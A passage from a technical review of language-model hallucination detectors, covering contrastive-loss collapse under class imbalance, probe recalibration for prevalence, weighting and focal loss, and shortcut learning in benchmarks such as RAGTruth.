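Mildenberger and colleagues support these results with a proof about the start of training. A network with random weights gives nearly the same embedding to every image, with cosines above 0.99. In that situation, every other example in the batch has almost the same share of SupCon's sum, 1/|A(i)|, where A(i) is the rest of the batch and P(i) the anchor's positives. Each positive then pulls the anchor with a strength of 1/|P(i)| − 1/|A(i)|, and each negative pushes it with a strength of 1/|A(i)|. Adding these up over the batch gives

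total pull = total push = 1 − |P(i)|/|A(i)|

The strength of the force separating an anchor from the other class equals that class's share of the batch. With equal classes, it is about 0.5 for every anchor. With a 1% minority, it is about 0.01 for anchors from the common class and about 0.99 for anchors from the rare class, but only one anchor in a hundred is from the rare class. The average over all anchors is 2π(1 − π), where π is the rare class's share of the batch, so it falls from 0.5 to about 0.02, a 25-fold drop.

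The proof uses this to put an upper limit on the gradient, the signal that changes the network's weights. It shows that training leaves the initial cluster slowly, but not that training must end there. The paper describes the limit as depending on the number of positives, but in the formula it depends on their share of the batch. Mildenberger and colleagues found that larger batches made results slightly worse and attributed this to the additional positives. However, a larger batch leaves the share unchanged, so the proof doesn't explain the effect.

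The loss also offers little reward for separating the classes. Moving from one shared point to two fully separate ones lowers the average SupCon loss by about

−π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π)

which is 0.69 with equal classes and 0.056 with a 1% minority. Complete separation is still the better solution, but the gain is 12 times smaller. Cross-entropy without class weights has exactly the same weakness, since going from a constant prediction to a perfect one lowers its loss by the same amount. Part of SupCon's shortfall may therefore come from the missing weights. The table supports this, because a version that evens out the contributions of the two classes did far better than plain SupCon at 5%.

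A hallucination detector may not start from the condition the proof assumes. Mildenberger and colleagues found that a network already trained on ImageNet gave different images embeddings with an average cosine similarity of only 0.09. A detector usually starts from a trained text encoder or a language model's hidden states, which already differ between outputs. Standardising the hidden states should also help, because it removes what they have in common. But a new projection layer with random weights could still bring the embeddings close together, so checking for collapse is worthwhile.

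### Two measures of collapse

The usual check is the average distance between embeddings of the same class. This distance is small when each class forms its own tight cluster, but also when both classes have collapsed into one cluster. By this measure, the embedding of the imbalanced images looked excellent.

Mildenberger and colleagues propose two measures based on distances between embeddings. Sample alignment accuracy is how often two altered copies of an image are closer to each other than to any other image. Class alignment consistency is the average share of an embedding's nearest 5% of neighbors that belong to its class. On the imbalanced plant images, sample alignment accuracy was about zero and class alignment consistency was close to 50%, so the two classes were almost evenly mixed everywhere.

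Class alignment consistency is more useful for a detector than sample alignment accuracy. It accounted for 69% of the variation in classification accuracy across datasets and methods, while the average distances accounted for almost none. Sample alignment accuracy measures whether the embedding still distinguishes individual examples, so it would be low if the embedding collapsed completely, but also if SupCon worked perfectly and mapped each class to a single point.

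Class alignment consistency for hallucinations should be calculated on equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful outputs. If only 2% of outputs are hallucinated, an embedding that completely mixes the two classes would still score 0.98² + 0.02², or about 96%.

### Two remedies

The first remedy, Supervised Minority, applies SupCon only to anchors from the rare class. For an anchor from the common class, the one positive is an altered copy of the same image, as in contrastive learning without labels. This lets the common class spread out while the rare class stays clustered. When the rare class made up 1% of the data, the method raised average balanced accuracy from 55.9% to 79.8%.

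The second remedy, Supervised Prototypes, uses the two opposite prototypes described earlier and pulls an example toward its class's prototype only while the example is far from it. It did slightly worse than Supervised Minority on the natural images when the minority class made up 1% of the examples, but did best on three of the four medical datasets. On the heart scans, its AUROC was 0.779, compared with 0.777 for Supervised Minority and 0.619 for SupCon. Mildenberger and colleagues found no clear rule for choosing between the two remedies and recommend trying both.

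Much of the improvement seems to come from weakening the attraction within the common class. An older method that allows each anchor only three positives already reached 75.2% at a 1% minority. In another experiment, on insects with a 5% minority, the researchers varied how much label information the common class used. Accuracy was 84.1% with none of it and 80.5% with 90%, but only 62.6% with all of it.

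*Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) argues that contrastive learning mitigates class imbalance, and reports that using more negatives usually helps when the imbalance is severe. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the failure of SupCon, because the paper analyzes InfoNCE, which doesn't pull all the examples of a class together. Supervised Minority applies an InfoNCE-type loss to the common class.

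Another advantage of prototypes is that an example doesn't need a partner in its batch. *IConE* (2026) compares images with a stored table of vectors instead of the rest of the batch. It reports particularly large advantages on minority classes when the imbalance is high, and a version with one stored vector per class beat ordinary cross-entropy.

None of these experiments used hallucinated text. Supervised Prototypes and Supervised Minority also need altered copies of each example. Cropping or recolouring an image rarely changes what it shows, but rewording an output can introduce or remove an error. Limiting the number of positives would be easier to try on hallucinations, since it needs only the labels.

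### Rare types of hallucination

The closest evidence on hallucinated text concerns rare types of error. Crivoi and Uban (2025), in *SciBERT Meets Contrastive Learning*, built a detector for a public competition on scientific claims. Each claim came from an AI-written answer, and the detector had to compare it with the abstracts that the answer cited. They fine-tuned SciBERT, a text encoder for scientific writing, with the loss

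L = 0.3 (triplet + InfoNCE) + 0.7 cross-entropy

One task had three classes (supported, contradicted and unverifiable), and the other had eight. Hallucination as a whole was not rare, since only 37% of the claims were supported. But the eight classes were very uneven, from 1,333 supported claims to 59 with missing information. To compensate, Crivoi and Uban weighted each class by

wᵢ = N / (K nᵢ)

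where N is the number of examples, K the number of classes and nᵢ the size of class i. A claim with missing information had a weight of 7.61, and a supported claim 0.337. Missing information was still the hardest class.

The performance measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a class of 59 examples counts as much as one of 1,333.

| Task | Plain SciBERT, validation | Full system, validation | Full system, test |
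|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes | 0.601 | 0.626 | 0.51 |
| Eight classes | 0.586 | 0.632 | 0.43 |

The gain over plain SciBERT doesn't isolate the effect of contrastive training, because plain SciBERT was also trained without class weights, at a lower learning rate, and for at most 10 passes through the data rather than 25. The class weights could well account for much of the gain in the rarest class, of which plain SciBERT recognised almost no examples. The paper is inconsistent about where the gain was greatest. It was in the common and medium-sized classes according to the conclusion, but in the rare ones according to the appendix.

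The drop from validation to test is much larger than the gain. Crivoi and Uban chose the best training pass by its validation score, which makes that score too optimistic, and the rare classes add a lot of noise. The published class sizes add up to 3,592, which appears to be the whole labelled set and not just the training part. If so, the validation set had only about nine claims with missing information. Classifying one more of them correctly would raise recall for that class by 11 percentage points and macro-F1 by roughly one point.

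Rare types were also the hardest to detect in *HalluScope* (2026), which sorts the hallucinations of models that process images and text into 12 types. *HalluScope* attributes the low scores to class imbalance, but a rare type may also be inherently harder to detect. For example, a detector has to identify what is missing from a claim to recognize that it omits something important, and more training examples might not make that easy.

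### How rarity affects a linear probe

For a linear probe, prevalence mainly affects the intercept b. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best weights are Fisher's direction Σ⁻¹d, which doesn't contain the prevalence. The best intercept is

b = ½(μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀ − μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁) + log(π / (1 − π))

When the prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, the last term falls from 0 to −3.89. This lowers every probability but doesn't change the ranking of the outputs or the AUROC.

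This makes it possible to correct a finished detector without retraining it. Suppose that it gives an output a probability p, that the prevalence in its training data was π, and that the prevalence in use is π′. The corrected log-odds are

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(π′ / (1 − π′)) − log(π / (1 − π))

If a probe trained on equal numbers of hallucinated and non-hallucinated outputs gives an output a 0.9 probability of being hallucinated, that probability should be corrected to 0.155 when only 2% of outputs are hallucinated. At that rate, an output needs an original probability of 0.98 to reach a corrected probability of 0.5.

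Correcting the probabilities for a new prevalence assumes that only the proportion of hallucinated outputs has changed, and that hallucinated and faithful outputs each still look like those in training. If a newer model makes fewer and subtler errors, the corrected probabilities will be wrong. The user also has to estimate the new prevalence by checking a random sample. If 10 of 500 outputs are hallucinated, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.6%.

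Zohrabi and colleagues use a more detailed version of this correction. In image captions, hallucinated objects tend to appear later than real ones, and the model is less likely to mention them again. They therefore balance the classes separately for each combination of position and repetition, so that neither can serve as a clue. A small neural network trained on this data gives a probability f that an object is correct. A second network, trained on the natural mix, estimates the probability g from position and repetition alone. The final probability that the object is correct is

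p = fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))

In an experiment with the first network alone, they varied the balance of both the training and the test data.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 89.8% | 0.922 |
| Balanced | Natural | 87.2% | 0.923 |
| Natural | Balanced | 72.5% | 0.876 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 77.6% | 0.877 |

Balancing the training data changed accuracy by 3 to 5 points but AUROC by only 0.001, as expected if balancing mostly shifts the intercept. The full method, with the second network, had an accuracy of 90.0% and an AUROC of 0.935. Using a single prevalence for all objects couldn't improve the AUROC, but g varies by object, so it can change how they rank.

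Balancing helped more with unusual cases, such as hallucinated objects near the start of a caption and correct ones near the end. Zohrabi and colleagues found that the full method classified 62.3% of these objects correctly, compared with 52.7% for a network trained normally on the natural mix.

### Too few examples to find the direction

The second effect of rarity on a probe is noise, and no change to the intercept can remove it. The probe has to estimate the average hidden state of the hallucinated outputs from very few examples. Along any direction with variance σ² within each class, the error in the estimated mean shift has a variance of

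σ² (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

where n₁ is the number of hallucinated outputs and n₀ the number of faithful ones. With 5,000 labelled outputs at 2% prevalence, n₁ is 100 and n₀ is 4,900. The error is then the same as with 392 outputs split evenly. Labelling more faithful outputs would barely help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 400 evenly split ones. An annotator's time is better spent on outputs that are likely to be hallucinated.

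The noise can greatly reduce a probe's AUROC when the hidden states have thousands of dimensions. In the earlier example, there are 4,096 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, and the class averages differ by 2 in just one of them. The ideal probe has an AUROC of 0.92. If the probe instead uses the estimated mean shift as its direction, small errors in the other 4,095 numbers add up. Its AUROC is about 0.85 with 2,500 outputs of each class, but about 0.66 with 100 hallucinated and 4,900 faithful outputs. Reducing the hidden states to fewer numbers should therefore help even more when one class is rare, provided the remaining numbers still contain the signal.

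### Weighting, resampling and focal loss

Class weights multiply the loss of each hallucinated output, usually by the inverse of the class's frequency. For a linear probe with plenty of data, this has about the same effect as changing the prevalence in the formula for b. Rathmayr and colleagues used balanced class weights, but in RAGTruth these were only about 1.16 for hallucinated responses and 0.88 for faithful ones, so they can't have made much difference. Gupta and Buscaldi, whose classes were far more uneven, gave the first tokens of hallucinated stretches weights of 20 to 300.

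Giving the rare class more weight distorts the detector's probabilities. A weight of 20 multiplies the odds by about 20, so a token with a 5% chance of being hallucinated gets a score just above 0.5. At the default threshold of 0.5, the detector will then flag many tokens that are almost certainly fine.

Resampling changes the training data instead of the loss. Oversampling repeats examples from the rare class. For logistic regression, including each hallucinated output 49 times is the same as giving it a weight of 49. However, if the experimenter splits the data after oversampling, copies of the same output can end up in both the training and test data. Undersampling discards examples from the common class. With 100 hallucinated and 4,900 faithful outputs, keeping only 100 faithful ones would almost double the variance of the estimated mean shift.

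In contrastive training, oversampling guarantees that batches contain pairs, but a pair made of two copies of one output teaches the encoder nothing.

Focal loss reduces the influence of examples that the detector already classifies well. If q is the probability that the detector gives to the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ log q

With γ = 2, an example with q = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its ordinary loss, and one with q = 0.5 contributes a quarter. This is meant to keep the many easy faithful tokens from outweighing the few hallucinated ones.

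None of these methods solved the imbalance problem for the image networks of Mildenberger and colleagues. When the minority class made up 1% of the data, average balanced accuracy was 54.3% for focal loss, 53.3% for oversampling and 54.2% for undersampling, all below the 60.1% for weighted cross-entropy.

In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text encoder to mark unsupported tokens in answers about long documents, and compared several losses on RAGTruth's validation data. Ordinary cross-entropy, the simplest, had the best F1. Focal loss and heavy class weights raised recall but sharply reduced precision, because the detector labelled many supported tokens as hallucinated. They give no figures for this comparison and don't state whether they adjusted the threshold for each loss. Heavy weights on the rare class raise its predicted probabilities, so they should cause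 over-prediction at a fixed threshold, and raising the threshold might have corrected it. Over-prediction with focal loss is harder to explain, because focal loss treats both classes alike and in theory should move probabilities towards 0.5 without pushing them past it. But many versions also include a class weight, and theirs may have been one of them.

The share of hallucinated examples in the training data has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues added question-answering datasets in which 89% to 100% of the examples were hallucinated, and the detector then predicted hallucinations too often and its F1 fell. Huang and Lane observed the same with a classifier trained on PsiloQA, a synthetic dataset in which 96% of the examples contain hallucinations. Its F1 for marking hallucinated words was 0.547 on the older summaries, where such words are common, and 0.053 on RAGTruth's summaries, where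 they are rare. A detector trained on RAGTruth instead marked too few words on summaries with more hallucinations. Correcting for prevalence might have reduced both errors, but neither study tried it, and the datasets also differ in their texts and in how annotators marked them.

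## Do the detectors find hallucination or something that goes with it?

A detector can also look better than it is when one kind of text contains more hallucinations than another, because it can score well by recognising the kind of text without checking any claims. Researchers call such a clue a shortcut. The task, the model that wrote the response, the response's length and the style of invented wrong answers can all be shortcuts.

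### A detector that recognises only the dataset

Suppose a test combines 100 outputs from dataset A, 80 of them hallucinated, with 100 outputs from dataset B, 20 of them hallucinated. A detector gives every output from A a score of 1 and every output from B a score of 0. Its AUROC within each dataset is 0.5, because all the scores are tied. On the combined test, it flags 80% of the hallucinated outputs with a false positive rate of 20%. The AUROC of a detector with only two possible scores is the average of its recall and 1 minus its false positive rate, so this detector's AUROC on the combined test is 0.80.

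Real datasets can differ by much more. *HalluScan* (2026) reports that small models hallucinated on 93% of the questions in TruthfulQA, 74% in Natural Questions and 2.5% in ARC-Challenge, which is multiple-choice. If each dataset supplied the same number of outputs, ranking the outputs by dataset alone would give an AUROC of 0.91. The detectors in that study averaged between 0.545 and 0.660 within the three datasets.

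The AUROC of a combined test is a weighted average:

AUROC = sW + (1 − s)B

Here s is the share of pairs (one hallucinated output and one faithful one) in which both outputs come from the same dataset. W is the AUROC on those pairs, and B is the AUROC on pairs from different datasets. In the example with A and B, s is 0.32, W is 0.5 and B is 0.94. In about two thirds of the pairs, therefore, recognising the dataset improves the detector's score.

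### Why a probe and a contrastive loss both take the shortcut

A probe's loss falls whenever its direction predicts the labels better, whatever the reason. In the example, a probe that always gives a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.693. A probe that distinguishes the datasets can give 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, lowering the loss to 0.500. This requires only a direction along which the datasets differ, which hidden states usually contain because they reflect topic and format.

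SupCon also rewards the shortcut, though less strongly. Suppose an encoder puts all of A at one point and all of B at another, with a cosine of c between them. In a large batch with N outputs, half from each dataset, an average of 32% of an anchor's positives come from the other dataset. The average loss is then

L = log(N/2) + log(1 + e^(−x)) + 0.32x, where x = (1 − c)/τ

If the two points coincide, x is 0 and the last two terms add up to 0.693. Their sum is lowest, at 0.627, when x = 0.75. With a temperature of 0.1, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.92, so minimizing the loss separates the datasets only slightly. But a linear classifier fitted to these embeddings could still use the small gap and would reach the same AUROC of 0.80.

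When a triplet loss compares two outputs for the same source, as Yamada and Arase's does, recognising the dataset doesn't help the encoder, because both outputs belong to it. Recognising which model wrote each output can still help. In RAGTruth, the hallucination rate is 9.3% for GPT-4 and 55.8% for Mistral 7B. If their errors were independent, Mistral would be the one that hallucinated in 92% of the cases where exactly one of them did. An encoder could get most of these triples right by learning Mistral's style.

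### The task shortcut in RAGTruth

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that a shortcut explained much of the reported success on RAGTruth. Models hallucinate far more often on one of the dataset's three tasks, which is describing a business from structured data. Llama 2 13B hallucinated in 95% of its business descriptions but 31% of its summaries. For GPT-4, the rates were 28% and 8%.

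To see how well the task alone could predict hallucination, they built a "naïve classifier" that flags every business description and nothing else. On Llama 2 7B's test responses, it had an AUROC of 0.712. The published scores on the same data were 0.704 for Azaria and Mitchell's detector, 0.714 for SEP, and 0.733 and 0.746 for two versions of ReDeEP. SEP is a linear probe that predicts how much sampled answers would differ in meaning. ReDeEP estimates how much a model relies on the given passage and how much on what it learned in training.

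Dubanowska and colleagues' results imply that 123 of the 150 business descriptions were hallucinated, compared with 103 of the other 300 responses. The naïve classifier, which flags every business description, therefore has a recall of 123/226, or 54%, and a false positive rate of 27/224, or 12%.

A detector that uses hidden states can easily identify which task a prompt belongs to. The prompts for business descriptions contain JSON data, and a logistic regression on Llama 2 7B's last layer recognised these prompts with an AUROC of 1.0.

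As a control, Dubanowska and colleagues scored each task separately. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 7B. The last detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
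| Azaria and Mitchell's | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Linear probe | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.618 | 0.711 |

Every detector does at least as well on the combined test as on any single task. For ReDeEP, the formula above shows why. Only 27% of the response pairs in the combined test come from the same task, and ReDeEP's AUROC on these averages 0.55. Its AUROC on pairs from different tasks must have been about 0.80 to bring the overall figure to 0.732.

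Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that the leading methods have no clear advantage over linear probes. The probe may be even better than the table suggests. On questions and summaries, its published AUROC and recall are identical. This would happen if they calculated both from yes-or-no decisions and averaged the recall over the two classes. Calculating AUROC from these decisions instead of the probe's scores usually lowers it.

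### Near-random results on new data

The same detectors did badly on tasks and datasets they had not trained on. After training on RAGTruth, they had AUROCs of 0.485 to 0.552 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, with Llama 3 70B judging the answers. When they were trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another, their AUROCs were also mostly close to 0.5. Dubanowska and colleagues suspect that the detectors rely on cues specific to a task or dataset.

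Misplaced thresholds may explain part of this failure. In five of the six transfers between tasks, the sparse-autoencoder detector had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and a recall of 100%. A detector that flags every response gets this result if AUROC is calculated from its yes-or-no decisions, even if its scores still rank the responses well. But thresholds are unlikely to explain all of the failure, because Azaria and Mitchell's detector, whose AUROC seems to be calculated from its scores, reached only 0.46 to 0.65 when transferred between tasks.

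Newer results are better. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their observer probes on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval without further training. AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. They averaged over all the tokens of a response, whereas Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probe used only the last token. HaluEval's invented errors may also be easier to detect than real ones. Still, the results on summaries are low even though RAGTruth also contains summaries.

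The task shortcut explains only a small part of the observer probes' success on RAGTruth itself. The best probe's AUROC was 0.894 on the combined test and 0.859 when Rathmayr and colleagues averaged over the three tasks.

### Invented answers as a shortcut

*PARALLAX* tests 22 detectors on six datasets, using Llama 3.3 70B for the full comparison and eleven other models for a few of the detectors. It describes a fault in four of the datasets. HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions supply a right and a wrong answer, and the prompt contains both, so the wording of the answers may give away the label. In the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, models wrote the responses freely and the labels came afterwards.

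To measure the effect of wording, *PARALLAX* includes a control that compares the words of each answer with those of a reference answer, giving more weight to rare words. The control uses no hidden states. The table shows its AUROC next to those of four detectors. SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's method, here with a logistic regression in place of their neural network. MIND and HaloScope, which appeared in the OpenHalDet comparison, need few or no hallucination labels.

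| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

DRIFT, the study's own probe, averages the response's hidden states at each of four upper layers, takes the difference between each pair of layers, and applies a logistic regression to the 49,164 resulting numbers. Joining the layers' hidden states end to end worked about as well, so the differences seem to add little. On HaluEval, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 on the supplied answers to 0.62 on freely generated ones.

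*PARALLAX* concludes that only SAPLMA and DRIFT, both supervised probes on upper layers, consistently stay above chance under these controls. The evidence is strongest on HaluBench, where each averaged 0.879 over the twelve models. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA leads the text-only control by only 0.06 and DRIFT by only 0.04, and DRIFT's average over the twelve models, 0.669, is below the control's score.

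The control is hard to interpret. It uses a reference answer, which a detector in ordinary use doesn't have, so its score of 0.98 on HaluEval doesn't prove that hidden-state detectors exploit wording. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, although Aiersilan reached nearly perfect scores on its questions with a similar probe. The control also scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording may help on that dataset too. However, *PARALLAX* elsewhere describes the control as at chance on freely generated text.

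*PARALLAX* also presents RAGTruth as an unsolved problem for detectors that use hidden states. It says every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but its table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. The test was small, with only 400 responses for training the probes and 100 for testing, which gives a standard error of about 0.06. A linear probe did far better in a later and much larger test by Rathmayr and colleagues.

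Other studies support the concern about supplied answers. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval but was much weaker on naturally occurring hallucinations. *Circe* (2026) used answers that Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote itself to test a set of linear probes trained on TruthfulQA's supplied answers, as well as MIND. AUROC was between 0.458 and 0.575 on four sets of questions. The probes failed even on TruthfulQA, whose questions they had been trained on.

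### Attempts to make detectors transfer

If much of what changes between datasets comes from the questions, removing the question's influence might leave a more general signal. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tried this with a method called QAOD. They take the hidden state at the last token of the question, h_Q, and at the last token of the answer, h_A, and compute

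v = h_A − (h_A·h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q

QAOD subtracts the part of h_A that points along h_Q. If h_Q = (2, 0) and h_A = (3, 1), that part is (3, 0) and the remainder v is (0, 1). The direction it removes is different for every question. It then selects the layers and vector components in which the two classes differ most relative to their scatter, and passes them to a small neural network.

Yao and colleagues trained on three sets of general questions and tested on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table gives the AUROCs on BioASQ.

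| Model | Azaria and Mitchell's detector | QAOD | QAOD with the question's hidden state added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.592 | 0.722 | 0.710 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.568 | 0.756 | 0.653 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.553 | 0.767 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.743 |

When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, adding the question's hidden state improved detection in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. On the new dataset it made detection worse for every model, as we would expect if the question's hidden state offers a shortcut.

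The subtraction accounts for only part of QAOD's gain. With the same selection of layers and numbers but no subtraction, the answer's hidden states gave 0.661 for Qwen3 14B and 0.724 for Qwen3 30B, well above the older detector. The results also come from one new dataset and one random seed.

A version that used only the question reached 0.711 and 0.730 on the same two models, higher than the version that used only the answer. It must have learned which questions a model tends to get wrong. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) separates predictions based on properties of the question that are the same for any model, such as its subject or format, from those based on the particular model's knowledge. Either can be useful for deciding which answers to check. But a question-only detector can't distinguish right and wrong answers to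 the same question, so it would give the same score to the bridge summaries with 1932 and 1923.

In *DRIFT* (January 2026), Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues also predict errors from the question. Their method shares only its name with the probe in *PARALLAX*. They train a small neural network, either plain or a transformer, on the hidden states of a single middle layer. Using layer 19 of Qwen2.5 7B, they trained it on one of four question sets at a time and tested it on the others. Most AUROCs on those other sets were between 0.72 and 0.88 with the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer as well.

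These are the best transfer results among the detectors discussed here that were trained on short answers, but three of the four datasets consist of short, open factual questions. Transfer is harder between less similar tasks. Mrykhin and Malykh tested transfer between trivia, arithmetic and medical questions and got no higher than 0.63. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) detects hallucinations from individual neurons and reports an average AUROC of 0.783 within a subject area and 0.563 across six areas. If the directions that indicate hallucination are nearly at right angles in different datasets, as Lee and colleagues found, we can't expect a single linear probe to transfer well.

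Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, have the model continue the conversation after its first answer and measure how sharply its uncertainty rises and falls. The swings were larger after hallucinated answers in all the subject areas they tested, and they report that the method transfers better than earlier detectors. The extra turns make it slower than a probe.

### Contrastive training under the same controls

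Neither Dubanowska and colleagues nor *PARALLAX* tested a detector trained with a supervised contrastive loss. Suresh and colleagues found that CLAP transferred slightly better than single-layer probes for most models, but it is unclear whether CLAP's loss is contrastive.

Lin and colleagues came closest to testing this with their text encoder, CPIL. They trained it on one collection of claims and tested it on eleven datasets, calculating F1 separately for each. This kept the scores from being inflated by differences in how common hallucinations are across datasets, as happens in a combined test. Each negative pair shares a document, so the contrastive stage can't use the document as a shortcut, but the final stage trains on single claims and could still learn a shortcut.

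Lin and colleagues also tried pairing claims at random, regardless of document. This lowered the average F1 from 0.791 to 0.774, but most of the difference came from the one news dataset that also accounted for most of CPIL's gain over ordinary training. On the other ten datasets, the average fell from 0.779 to 0.775. They report no baseline that uses only length. There is too little evidence to say whether contrastive training makes a detector more or less dependent on shortcuts, or to assume that such detectors would fail tests for them.

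### Checks to look for

A high score means more if the study includes the following checks.

- A baseline that uses only the dataset, the task or the model that wrote the text. If it comes close to the detector's score, the detector may have learned little else. Separate scores for each group serve the same purpose.

- A baseline that uses only length. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the length of a Llama model's answer gave AUROCs of 0.640 to 0.687 on three question sets, close to some much more complex detectors. On RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues got 0.712 from length on questions but about 0.5 on the other two tasks. A study can also compare only outputs of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this, and its detector scored at least 0.955 in each of four length bands.

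- Labels that don't share the detector's bias. Suppose an automatic check marks long correct answers as hallucinated because they look unlike a short reference, and the detector also gives long answers high scores. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias common to both shifts the AUROC systematically, so a larger test won't remove it.

- A dataset that played no part in training or in choosing settings. ReDeEP trains no classifier on labels, but it has settings to tune. On Dolly, another dataset with source passages, its AUROC was 0.622 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.501 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

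- Text from a model that was absent from the training data. Obeso and colleagues compared five models and found that probes trained on one model's text usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC on another's. Their probes therefore can't depend much on the style of one writer.

- Errors that arose naturally, preferably in the model's own answers if the detector is meant for them. *HalluPeer* (2026) trains detectors on errors that a language model inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers. The best one then caught all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 reviews, so training on invented errors can work. But it also flagged 22% of the sound reviews, which means that only about 7% of its flags were correct.
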